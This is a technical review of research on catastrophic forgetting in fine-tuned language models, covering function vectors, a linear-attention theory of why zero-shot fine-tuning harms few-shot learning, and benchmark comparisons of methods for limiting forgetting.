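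Function vectors also partly predicted forgetting. Before each stage of training, Jiang and colleagues compared the vector for the upcoming task with those for the general tasks. The less similar the two vectors were, the more the general task's score tended to fall. Earlier studies of smaller networks had found more forgetting when tasks were more similar, because similar tasks compete for the same features. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large language model has room for a new function alongside the old ones, but that a very different new function makes it harder for the model to select the right one.

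In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) found much larger internal changes in a different model, Gemma 3 1B. They updated all its weights, whereas Jiang and colleagues mostly used LoRA. After training on entailment questions, only two of the ten most important heads were still in the top ten, and the function vector's similarity to the original was 0.28. After training on French translation, three remained and the similarity was 0.58. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses between two ways to read an ambiguous sentence, fell almost to zero in both cases. Guessing would get about half right, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

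Adila and colleagues then tried a method that adds copies of some of the model's neurons and trains only the copies. WinoGrande accuracy barely changed, and the similarities were 0.95 and 0.76, but only five of the original top ten heads were still in the top ten. A model can therefore keep its score while its list of important heads changes considerably, so the list alone is a poor measure of forgetting. Jiang and colleagues found that the list changed only slowly during training in Llama-2-7B-chat, so they extracted vectors from the same heads throughout.

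### Adding and subtracting vectors

More training could shift the vector and lower the score independently, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the shift causes forgetting. Jiang and colleagues therefore changed the activations of fine-tuned models while the models answered benchmark questions, without changing the weights.

In one experiment, adding the benchmark's function vector, taken from the original model, to the fine-tuned model's representation raised HellaSwag scores by 7.3 points on average in one set of tests. In the other, subtracting the function vector for summarization, the task the model had just learned, raised one score from 39.5 to 49.1. We would expect this second gain if the fine-tuned model treats HellaSwag questions partly as requests for a summary.

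(Jiang and colleagues describe the 39.5 as a HellaSwag score, but none of the final HellaSwag scores they report has that value. It matches Llama-2-7B's zero-shot score on CommonsenseQA after the summarization sequence. If that is the right benchmark, the original score was 57.4, and the subtraction recovered a little over half of the loss.)

The true gains are probably somewhat smaller, because Jiang and colleagues tried adding the vector at five layers and reported the best result for each model. The best of five noisy scores tends to look like an improvement even if the vector has no effect. With 190 questions and a standard error of 3.6 points, the highest of five independent scores would average about 4 points above the true value. The five runs used the same questions, so the actual bias should be lower, but it could still account for part of a 7.3-point gain. Choosing the layer on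 one set of questions and testing on another would remove this bias.

Another concern is that any disturbance might break a fine-tuned model's habit. Jiang and colleagues report that random vectors had a negligible effect, but they describe that test for the original model, which did not have that habit.

### Whether the old functions survive

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the old functions remain after fine-tuning but are "overshadowed by newly introduced functions". The recovered points partly support this, because the added vector identifies a task but contains none of the answers. A model that had lost the ability to do HellaSwag shouldn't improve much when the vector is added.

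But recovery was partial, and the experiments don't distinguish between several possible reasons. Fine-tuning may have damaged the function itself. The missing points could also reflect the limits of the method, since even in an undamaged GPT-J, adding a function vector produced correct answers to only 57.5% of the questions that the model could answer with demonstrations. Or fine-tuning may have changed the later layers so that they no longer respond to the old vector as before, even if they can still do the task.

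There is also some doubt about what the vector represents. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from three kinds of prompt: open-ended questions in English, the same in another language, and multiple choice. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.90, even for different relations.

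Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty". Adding an antonym vector taken from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector taken from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because the answer options in those prompts began with one.

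HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests. If fine-tuning changes how a model represents the multiple-choice format, the function vector could shift far even though the model still understands the questions. Adding the original vector could then raise the score just by getting the model to answer with a letter again. If so, the shift would reflect the same format specialization that Wang and colleagues found in mT5. Counting how many of the recovered answers had previously been in the wrong format would be one way to check.

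Opiełka and colleagues also found a different set of heads that represent the relation much more consistently across prompt formats. The two sets hardly overlap, and in Llama 3.1 8B only one head was in the top 20 for both. Vectors from these other heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format of the prompts they came from, though their effects were usually weaker than those of a function vector from a matching format. Measuring both kinds of vector before and after narrow fine-tuning could show whether the training changes how the model represents a task or only how it handles the format.

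*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024), the forerunner to this line of work, makes a slightly different distinction between what models forget and what they retain. It reports that models tend to forget how to follow instructions rather than what they know about the world, and links this to changes in similar internal vectors.

Overshadowing and erasure can also happen in the same model. When Palit and colleagues undid the shared shift that had hidden old facts in their small model, recall of those facts returned almost completely. But smaller changes affecting individual facts built up as training continued, and undoing the shift helped less and less. Old facts whose answers lay in the same part of the vocabulary as the new ones hardly benefited, because these individual changes caused most of their drop in recall.

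This suggests that the answer for language models may depend on how long training lasts and how closely the old and new tasks are related. We would expect a mixture of hidden and damaged abilities to produce the partial recovery that Jiang and colleagues saw, but we can't tell the proportions from that result.

### Why demonstrations don't rescue the model

If forgetting comes from inferring the wrong task, demonstrations should protect against it. Suppose that after sentiment training, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a model treats a trivia question without demonstrations as sentiment analysis rather than trivia. If each trivia demonstration is ten times as likely under trivia as under sentiment analysis, three demonstrations make the odds even, and five make them 100 to 1 in favour of trivia. The zero-shot score should therefore collapse while the few-shot score hardly changes.

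In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, few-shot scores fell further than zero-shot scores. A stronger general tendency toward the trained task can't fully explain this, so fine-tuning must also have impaired how the model uses demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning overfits the mapping from demonstrations to tasks, so that few-shot prompts also activate the trained task.

This locates the problem but doesn't explain why training on prompts without demonstrations should distort the model's response to prompts with demonstrations more than its response to prompts without them. As evidence, Jiang and colleagues cite the summarization sequence, in which Llama-2-7B's five-shot CommonsenseQA score dropped and recovered along with the function vector. But that was the one case in which the CommonsenseQA score ended up falling less few-shot than zero-shot, so it is an odd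 basis for explaining larger few-shot drops.

More specifically, models may use different mechanisms to infer a task from an instruction than from demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the extraction method to prompts with an instruction but no demonstrations. They replaced the shuffled demonstrations with text that was uninformative about the task, and looked for heads that restored the correct answer. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on uninstructed questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

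Most of the heads were different from those for demonstrations. The top 20 lists for the two types of prompt shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, although for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well. The heads for demonstrations also had larger individual effects, so inferring a task from examples seems to depend more on a few heads.

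Instruction vectors generally worked better in chat models than in the corresponding base models. The number of shared heads was the same before and after post-training, so Davidson and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning adds another way to infer a task and leaves the existing one largely unchanged.

If the two routes are partly separate, narrow fine-tuning could damage one more than the other. Training on an instruction followed by a single input uses the instruction route at every step and does nothing to preserve the route for examples. That would explain why few-shot scores fall further, but this is a guess, because Davidson and colleagues didn't study narrow fine-tuning.

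Their results also complicate the evidence from function vectors. Jiang and colleagues built all their vectors from ten-shot prompts but used them to explain losses in zero-shot scores. A vector built from demonstrations may miss much of what happens when the model has only an instruction. The close match with zero-shot HellaSwag scores suggests that these vectors capture something relevant, but vectors built from instructions might track zero-shot forgetting better.

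Another possible explanation comes from the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a model can identify the right task from demonstrations only if the information in them outweighs the oddness of a prompt made of unrelated examples. After training on thousands of prompts with a single input each, a prompt with six inputs may be more unusual for the model than it was before. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the drop in few-shot performance to changes in the attention weights, and derive which of those changes are harmful.

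### Training that keeps function vectors stable

If shifts in function vectors cause forgetting, preventing them should reduce it. Jiang and colleagues designed a training method to do this, which they call function-vector-guided training. It adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

ℓ = ℓ_LM + α₁ ℓ_FV + α₂ ℓ_KL

Here ℓ_LM is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct answer. The weights α₁ and α₂ were 1 and 0.08.

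The term ℓ_FV keeps the ten chosen heads close to their earlier behaviour. For each training input x, it adds up the squared differences between the heads' current outputs and their outputs before training on this task began:

ℓ_FV = Σ ‖h_before(x) − h_now(x)‖²

The term ℓ_KL concerns the model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues take the model as it was before the current task and add the task's function vector at layer 9, which prompts the model to do the task with the abilities it already has. They then penalize the model in training for departing from those predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

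ℓ_KL = KL( P_now(· | x) ‖ P_before, with vector added(· | x) )

The method is meant to make the model use an existing function for the new task rather than build a new one that interferes with others. It needs no data from the general benchmarks, but it does need the earlier model's outputs for every training input, so training takes more compute.

Jiang and colleagues added these terms to ordinary LoRA training and to three existing methods for limiting forgetting. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on four task sequences and measured GP and IP on six general benchmarks. Averaged over the 16 combinations of method and task sequence, GP was 5.4 points higher and IP 17.5 points higher with the added terms than without them. After sentiment training with LoRA and the added terms, GP was 49.8 and IP was 53.2, close to the original model's 49.9 and 54.4.

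The gains in IP were smaller for the other two models they tested. These are the average changes from adding the two terms to ordinary LoRA training, over the same four sequences:

| Model | Change in GP | Change in IP | Change in FP (trained tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | +4.2 | +19.1 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | +5.1 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | +0.7 | +7.1 | +2.7 |

Mistral's GP fell by 2.4 points on the mixed sequence and 1.5 on the TRACE tasks. In both cases, ordinary LoRA training had raised GP above the original model's score, and the added terms lowered it again. A method that keeps a model close to its earlier state can prevent improvements as well as losses.

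The added terms also lowered some scores on the trained tasks. The largest drop came when Jiang and colleagues combined them with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Llama-2-7B's final score on the trained tasks in TRACE fell by 8.8 points, from 54.2 to 45.5. With InsCL, which mixes in examples from earlier tasks, the score on the mixed sequence fell by 2.8 points for Llama-3 and 2.2 for Llama-2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the older examples and the added terms pull the weights in different directions. They call the overall reduction negligible, which is fair for the average, since the score on trained tasks rose by 1.7 points over the 16 Llama-2-7B combinations. But someone who already uses EWC can't assume that adding the terms will leave scores on the trained tasks unharmed.

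The large gains in IP make it likely that the method protects a model's use of demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that function vectors are the reason. The ℓ_KL term ties the new model's predictions to the old one's, which would limit drift even if function vectors had nothing to do with forgetting. Jiang and colleagues also tried model averaging, which blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones without using function vectors. This also kept the vectors more stable and raised IP by 16.6 points after Llama-2-7B's sentiment training, compared with 25.5 for their own method. Stable vectors may partly show that a model has stayed close to its original state in general.

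An internal measure can also stop being informative once a model is trained to raise it. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, measured how much Llama-2-7B's attention pattern changed when they replaced correct demonstrations with mislabelled ones. A high value would suggest that the model uses the demonstrations. When they added a term to the training loss that rewarded high values, the measure rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost the maximum possible, but correct demonstrations still gave no advantage over mislabelled ones on a question-answering test. Accuracy on 240 MMLU questions was 27.9%, close to guessing, compared with 37.5% after the same training without the extra term.

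On a simpler classification test with arbitrary labels, however, the extra term seemed to help. The original model was 30.6 points more accurate with correct demonstrations than with swapped labels. The gap was 18.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.2 points with the extra term. So the measure captured only one of the two uses of demonstrations, while general ability declined.

Function-vector-guided training is less prone to this problem because it keeps activations near their earlier values rather than pushing a measure to an extreme. He and Hu found that a similar approach, keeping attention patterns close to the pretrained model's, preserved MMLU accuracy much better. Jiang and colleagues also checked the benchmark scores directly. Without those scores, stable function vectors would be little evidence that the model could still use demonstrations.

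## How changes to attention weights trade few-shot for zero-shot accuracy

Training a model on questions without demonstrations can make it worse at using demonstrations, even on the task it was trained for. Lee and colleagues worked out why this happens in a model with one attention layer that performs linear regression instead of processing language. The model is simple enough that they could derive the best weights for each kind of training and calculate the zero-shot and few-shot errors exactly. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to see whether similar trade-offs appear in a language model.

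### Regression tasks written as prompts

In this setup, a task is a rule for turning d numbers into one. An example would be pricing a flat from five features, such as its size and age, each measured as a difference from the average. The task vector θ contains the weight of each feature in the rule, and the answer is

y = θᵀx + noise

Here x contains the features of one flat, θᵀx is their sum weighted by θ, and the noise has variance σ². The inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ.

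A few-shot prompt contains n demonstrations and a question. Each demonstration is a column of numbers made up of a constant 1, the input and the answer. The question's column has the same form, with a 0 in place of the unknown answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question's column.

The attention layer combines the columns into a prediction. Its query and key matrices determine how much weight each column gets, and its value matrix determines what the column contributes. An ordinary transformer uses the softmax function to turn the query-key scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention omits this step, which makes the algebra manageable. Lee and colleagues also merge the query and key matrices into one, a simplification that *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes as common in theoretical studies.

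Without the entries that are zero in all the solutions below, the prediction for a question x is

prediction = (1/(n + 1)) × Σ score(j) × content(j)

score(j) = c + x_jᵀQx

content(j) = aᵀx_j + b·y_j

The sum runs over the n demonstrations and the question. The number c and the d × d block Q are parts of the query-key matrix, and the vector a and the number b are parts of the value matrix. The term x_jᵀQx compares the input of example j with the question. The term c gives every column the same score.

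The n-shot error is the average squared difference between the prediction and y over random prompts with n demonstrations. The zero-shot error is the same quantity without demonstrations. Lower is better, unlike with benchmark scores. No model can predict the noise, so the lowest possible error is the noise variance, σ². A model that always predicts zero has an error of σ² + θᵀΣθ, where θᵀΣθ is the signal, the variance of the noise-free answers. The examples below use five inputs, a noise variance of 0.1 and a signal of 1, so the lowest possible error is 0.1 and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.1.

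### What pretraining builds

Pretraining in this model means minimizing the few-shot error when every prompt has a new random task. The layer can only do well by inferring the task from the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues take the best weights from a theorem by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. With long training prompts, Q approaches Σ⁻¹ (the inverse of the covariance matrix), b approaches 1, and a and c are zero. The prediction is then roughly the average of

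y_j × (x_jᵀΣ⁻¹x)

over the demonstrations. An answer counts positively if its input points in the same direction as the question and negatively if it points the opposite way.

Suppose there is only one input, with a variance of 1, and the rule is to double it. The demonstrations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the question is 1. The comparison scores are 1 and −1, so the layer adds 2 × 1 and −2 × −1 to get 4. It then divides by the number of columns, which is three, and predicts 1.33. With 20 such demonstrations the prediction would be 1.90, and it approaches the correct answer of 2 as more are added.

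This calculation is the same as one step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) explains that if a regression starts with all its weights at zero, one step towards fitting the demonstrations gives it weights proportional to Σ y_j x_j. Multiplying these by x gives the layer's prediction. The paper also proves that a layer of this kind can't do better when the inputs are uncorrelated. An earlier experiment in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that a trained layer performed identically to one such step.

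Without demonstrations, the pretrained model has no answers to combine, so it predicts zero and has an error of 1.1. The formulas give a higher error of 1.98 with one demonstration, because one example is too little to estimate five unknown weights. The error falls to 1.03 with five demonstrations and 0.40 with 20, and with unlimited demonstrations it is 0.1 on any task. The few-shot gain can therefore be negative in this model before any fine-tuning.

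### Tuning every weight on zero-shot prompts

Fine-tuning now trains the model on one task, θ₀, using questions without demonstrations. The prompt has only one column, so the prediction is

zero-shot prediction = (c + xᵀQx) × aᵀx

The best possible prediction is θ₀ᵀx, which the model can match exactly with a = θ₀, c = 1 and Q = 0. (Doubling a and halving c would work equally well.) The term xᵀQx must be zero because it varies with the input's size, which would make some predictions too high and others too low. With these weights, the zero-shot error is 0.1, the lowest possible.

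But the Q block compares the demonstrations with the question. When Q is zero, every column gets the same score and the layer takes a plain average. In the doubling example, the two demonstrations then cancel out. The question's own column still contributes the correct answer, 2, but averaging over three columns reduces the prediction to 0.67, compared with 2 when there are no demonstrations. The prediction approaches zero as more demonstrations are added.

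This happens even on the trained task, where the demonstrations agree with what the model has learned. In the five-input example, a single demonstration raises the error from 0.1 to about 1.4, and with unlimited demonstrations the error is 1.1. Training doesn't discourage this because zero-shot prompts contain no demonstrations to compare with the question.

### Tuning only the value matrix

Lee and colleagues therefore propose freezing the query-key matrix and training only the value matrix. This keeps c = 0 and Q = Σ⁻¹, so the zero-shot prediction is

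zero-shot prediction = (xᵀΣ⁻¹x) × aᵀx

The best choice is a = θ₀/(d + 4). The prediction can't be perfect because the first factor still varies with the size of the input. The error is σ² plus 2/(d + 4) times the signal. For five inputs that is 0.1 + 2/9, or 0.322. The error shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and with 100 inputs it would be 0.119.

With demonstrations, the layer can still infer the task. Given enough of them, it predicts as if the task vector were

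bθ + θ₀/(d + 4)

where θ is the task in the prompt. If b = 1, the model identifies the task correctly but adds a small remnant of the trained one. The few-shot error is then 0.1 + 1/81, or 0.112, for every task.

Zero-shot training doesn't determine b, because b multiplies the answer in each column and the question's answer slot contains 0. Lee and colleagues choose the solution closest to the pretrained weights, which makes b approach 1 as the pretraining prompts get longer.

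### Adding a few-shot loss

Since b is free, further training can adjust it to improve few-shot performance without affecting zero-shot predictions. Lee and colleagues do this by adding a few-shot loss, which measures the error on prompts that contain demonstrations of the trained task. With many demonstrations, the best value is b = (d + 3)/(d + 4), or 8/9 for five inputs. The effective task vector is then 8/9 of the task in the prompt plus 1/9 of the trained task.

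When the prompt contains the trained task, this sum equals the correct vector, θ₀, and the error is 0.1. For the opposite task, −θ₀, in which every weight has the reverse sign, the sum is only −(7/9)θ₀. The missing 2/9 raises the error to 0.1 + 4/81, or about 0.149. The error increases less for tasks more similar to the trained one.

These are the errors for all four kinds of training, with unlimited demonstrations in the few-shot columns:

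| Training | Trained task, zero-shot | Trained task, few-shot | Opposite task, zero-shot | Opposite task, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All weights, zero-shot loss | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 0.322 | 0.112 | 3.433 | 0.112 |
| Value matrix, both losses | 0.322 | 0.1 | 3.433 | 0.149 |

(Two figure captions in the paper disagree with these formulas. One gives the zero-shot error after value-matrix tuning as 3.1, and another has the few-shot error after full tuning converging to 1, which leaves out the noise.)

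The main contrast also holds with a limited number of demonstrations. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 20 demonstrations, both in pretraining and in the few-shot loss. The formulas predict few-shot errors of about 0.35 on both the trained task and the opposite task after pretraining. The predicted errors on the two tasks are about 1.41 and 1.25 after full tuning, 0.34 and 0.40 after value-matrix tuning, and 0.32 and 0.46 after value-matrix tuning with both losses. The simulated models' errors on the trained task closely matched the predictions. Versions with separate query and key matrices or two attention heads showed the same trends, and value-matrix tuning without the few-shot loss gave the lowest 20-shot error on the opposite task of any fine-tuning method.

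When all the weights can change, the two losses conflict more directly. Starting from the fully tuned solution, a gradient step on the few-shot loss makes Q nonzero again, which begins to restore the comparison with demonstrations but makes the zero-shot fit inexact. In the five-input example, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise the zero-shot error from 0.1 to 0.2. In their language-model experiment, Lee and colleagues therefore gradually reduced the weight of the few-shot loss to zero during each pass through the data.

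### What the theory predicts for held-out tasks

The theory explains how few-shot performance can collapse on the trained task. But Jiang and colleagues measured performance on held-out tasks, where the theory doesn't always predict a larger few-shot loss.

After full tuning, the model treats every zero-shot question as an instance of the trained task. Its zero-shot error on another task θ is therefore

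σ² + (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀)

Let ρ be the similarity between the two tasks, from 1 for identical tasks through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposites. If both tasks have a signal of 1, fine-tuning changes the zero-shot error from 1.1 to 2.1 − 2ρ, a change of 1 − 2ρ. The few-shot error rises by 1 regardless of ρ.

Few-shot error therefore rises more than zero-shot error only if ρ is positive. For an unrelated task both errors rise by 1, and for the opposite task the zero-shot error rises by 3. The theory can explain why few-shot scores fell further on HellaSwag after sentiment training only if HellaSwag resembles sentiment analysis in some relevant way. There is no established way to measure ρ for language tasks, and Lee and colleagues leave this to future work.

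The pretrained model is also unrealistic because it has no zero-shot ability and predicts zero for every question. A real language model can often recognize a task from its wording, and the theory can't describe damage to that ability.

Two details of the attention layer also matter. The first is the constant score c, which Lee and colleagues added to the model used in earlier studies. Without it, the best zero-shot solution would be the one that value-matrix tuning produces, with Q still proportional to Σ⁻¹. Training all the weights would then not push the model to stop comparing demonstrations with the question.

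The theory also omits softmax. With softmax, the only column in a single-column prompt always gets a weight of 1, so zero-shot training could fit the task through the value matrix alone and wouldn't change the query-key matrix. A real question contains many tokens, so training does change how a language model compares them, but the theory doesn't show that those changes resemble the loss of Q.

### The test on Qwen2.5

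Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning for each question, and the models learned to produce both the reasoning and the answer. They trained for five passes through the data, applying rank-128 LoRA to the query, key and value matrices, either together or one at a time. For one more model, they tuned the value matrices and added a few-shot loss.

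They tested the models on four categories of MMLU questions, with no demonstrations and with seven. The first row of each table shows the original model's accuracy in percent, and the other rows show the change in points. These are the zero-shot results:

| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Query, key and value | +5.7 | +5.0 | −2.4 | +0.1 |
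| Query only | +2.4 | +1.7 | −3.3 | −2.7 |
| Key only | +2.8 | +3.9 | +0.1 | +3.6 |
| Value only | +6.6 | +6.3 | −5.5 | +2.6 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | +6.0 | +7.8 | −18.5 | +4.0 |

And these are the results with seven demonstrations:

| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 64.1 |
| Query, key and value | −4.1 | −2.1 | −5.1 | −1.2 |
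| Query only | −1.6 | −2.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Key only | −1.1 | −0.3 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Value only | −2.4 | −2.5 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | −1.8 | +0.2 | −6.5 | +0.6 |

Tuning all three matrices raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities, the trained subject, from 63.6% to 69.3% but lowered 7-shot accuracy from 70.1% to 66.1%. Demonstrations therefore raised accuracy by 6.5 points before tuning and lowered it by 3.2 points afterwards, as the theory predicts for the trained task. The 7-shot change was also worse than the zero-shot change in the other three categories. But all four categories come from the same benchmark as the training data, so they are much closer to that data than most held-out tasks in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

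Value-matrix tuning improved zero-shot humanities accuracy slightly more and reduced the 7-shot loss from 4.1 points to 2.4. On STEM, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points zero-shot but only 0.4 with demonstrations. This is also consistent with the theory, in which a model with a tuned value matrix can still infer a different task from demonstrations, but without them relies on what it learned from the trained task. It would still be an overstatement to say that the method preserved few-shot performance on humanities, because the gain from demonstrations there fell from 6.5 points to −2.5.

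### Results the theory doesn't explain

According to the theory, tuning only the query-key matrix should not change zero-shot predictions, because the pretrained value matrix has a = 0 and the prediction without demonstrations is therefore zero whatever the attention scores are. But zero-shot humanities accuracy rose by 2.4 points when Lee and colleagues tuned only the query matrix and by 2.8 points when they tuned only the key matrix.

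Key-only tuning raised average accuracy across the four categories by 2.6 points zero-shot and 1.0 point with seven demonstrations. No other method raised the 7-shot average. Value-matrix tuning raised the zero-shot average by 2.5 points but lowered the 7-shot average by 1.1. Lee and colleagues set the query-only and key-only models aside because these models gained less on humanities. That makes sense if the goal is to do well on the trained subject, but the key-only result is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing the query-key matrix causes the few-shot damage.

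Another reading is that the key-only model forgot less because it learned less. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) presents evidence for this from experiments on factual knowledge, in which training a single attention matrix greatly reduced both forgetting and the number of new facts the model learned. Forgetting depended on how much the model learned rather than on which part was trained. This could explain why the query-only and key-only models lost less 7-shot humanities accuracy than the model with all three matrices tuned. It doesn't explain the value-only result, since that model gained more zero-shot humanities accuracy and still lost less with demonstrations.

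The results with the few-shot loss only partly fit the theory. As predicted, the added loss improved 7-shot humanities accuracy, but by only 0.6 points compared with value-matrix tuning alone, and it lowered 7-shot STEM accuracy by 6.1 points. In the theory, the few-shot loss changes only b, which has no effect on zero-shot predictions, but in the experiment zero-shot STEM accuracy dropped by 18.5 points with the added loss and 5.5 without it. The 18.5-point drop is the largest change in either table, and the theory doesn't explain it. A change in answer format might, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many responses were invalid.

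On their conference poster, Lee and colleagues recommend value-matrix tuning for preserving general in-context learning, and adding the few-shot loss only when in-context learning matters just in the trained domain. The STEM results support their caution against using the added loss more broadly. Even value-matrix tuning alone has a noticeable drawback for users who also ask questions without examples outside the trained subject.

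### How strong the Qwen evidence is

The model with all three matrices tuned isn't equivalent to full tuning in the theory. LoRA limits the rank of each update, whereas the harmful change in the theory removes all of Q. Lee and colleagues also left the MLP layers unchanged. These layers process each token separately and contain much of a transformer's weights, but the theoretical model has no MLP layers.

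Leaving out the MLP layers may matter a great deal. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), tuning only the attention matrices of models that take both images and text caused little forgetting. Tuning the MLP layers caused more, apparently by shifting the models' outputs in general, and penalizing such shifts reduced the forgetting. The experiments didn't test the use of demonstrations separately, but they suggest that ordinary full fine-tuning can do damage that neither the theory nor the Qwen experiment covers.

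The test was also small, with 1,000 questions in total, or about 250 per category if they were evenly divided, so each category's score has a sampling error of about 3 points. Lee and colleagues report standard errors mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, but these come from running the same questions three times and don't include sampling error. The 1.7-point advantage of value-matrix tuning on 7-shot humanities amounts to about four questions. The 18.5-point STEM drop, about 46 questions, is far too large to be chance.

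The choice of learning rate could have exaggerated the contrast between zero-shot and 7-shot results. For each method, Lee and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the model with the best zero-shot humanities accuracy. They don't say whether they made this choice using questions separate from the test questions. If they used the test questions, the selection would have inflated the zero-shot humanities gains but not the 7-shot scores.

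Lee and colleagues ran another test because Qwen's earlier training may have included MMLU or similar questions. The task was to choose which of four ranges contained the number of words in an MMLU question. The original model scored 26.7% zero-shot, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With seven demonstrations, the model with a tuned value matrix scored 47.8% and the fully tuned one 46.6%. They describe the result as supportive rather than conclusive because the difference is so small. They also don't give the original model's 7-shot score, so it is unclear from this test whether either method preserved the ability to learn from demonstrations.

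Lee and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that they "empirically validate" the theory, but in the paper they call the MMLU results illustrative, which is a better description.

### Putting old attention weights back

Putting some of the original weights back into a fine-tuned model is a more direct way to find where the damage lies. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, did this with models that use linear attention in most layers and ordinary softmax attention in a few. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, then tested whether the models could find a fact hidden in a long text. After training, they restored only the query and key matrices in the softmax layers, or only the value matrices. In another version, they froze the query and key matrices during training.

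These are the results for a model with 2 billion parameters, in percent. The retrieval tests used texts of about 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Retrieval, easier test | Retrieval, harder test | MATH500 (mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0 | 30.4 | 4.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 48.4 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Query and key restored | 83.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Value restored | 36.6 | 15.2 | 32.1 |
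| Query and key frozen during training | 76.4 | 23.6 | 33.1 |

Restoring the query and key matrices recovered most of the retrieval loss and kept nearly all the improvement in mathematics. Restoring the value matrices worsened performance on the easier retrieval test. These results support the idea that fine-tuning can damage how a model selects information from its prompt while leaving the information it extracts largely usable. They also show that a real language model can learn a new skill with its query and key matrices frozen.

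Recovery was often much less complete. For a 9-billion-parameter model and texts twice as long, accuracy on the easier test fell from 67.2% to 9.4%, and the restoration raised it only to 19.6%. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained on ordinary instruction data without written-out reasoning, retrieval generally held steady or improved. They argue that reasoning data mainly strengthens links between nearby tokens, because each step follows from the one before it.

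Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen on written-out reasoning, so a similar shift towards nearby tokens could have weakened its use of demonstrations. But the retrieval losses were mostly at very long range. On the easier test with 32,000 tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 82.2%, and seven MMLU demonstrations are far shorter than 32,000 tokens. Finding a hidden fact is also a different skill from inferring a task from examples. Restoring Qwen's original query and key matrices and repeating the 7-shot test would show more directly whether changing them caused its few-shot losses.

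## How methods for limiting forgetting score in each setting

Developers can limit forgetting by penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small part of the model, mixing in older data, taking smaller training steps or repairing the model afterwards. How well a method seems to work can depend on whether the benchmark prompts include examples. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on sentiment tasks with two methods, the models' scores were almost the same zero-shot but differed by 11 points few-shot.

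### Four methods tested both ways

Jiang and colleagues used four existing methods as baselines for their function-vector-guided training, and measured GP and IP for each. All four use LoRA's added pairs of thin matrices, known as adapters:

- Plain LoRA trains a new adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains one larger adapter throughout, with a penalty for changing important weights.
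- O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task, with a penalty for overlap with the earlier adapters.
- InsCL mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the data for the new one.

These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. The last column is FP, the final zero-shot average on the trained tasks.

| Training sequence | Method | GP | IP | Few-shot gain | Trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 49.9 | 54.4 | +4.6 | |
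| Sentiment | Plain LoRA | 45.8 | 27.7 | −18.1 | 83.8 |
| | EWC | 46.1 | 38.8 | −7.3 | 85.0 |
| | O-LoRA | 41.5 | 20.5 | −21.0 | 79.3 |
| | InsCL | 44.0 | 35.7 | −8.3 | 81.7 |
| Mixed | Plain LoRA | 47.6 | 37.2 | −10.3 | 54.3 |
| | EWC | 44.5 | 41.7 | −2.8 | 55.9 |
| | O-LoRA | 50.2 | 39.5 | −10.6 | 56.9 |
| | InsCL | 49.8 | 43.1 | −6.7 | 60.8 |
| Six TRACE tasks | Plain LoRA | 46.2 | 38.1 | −8.1 | 41.2 |
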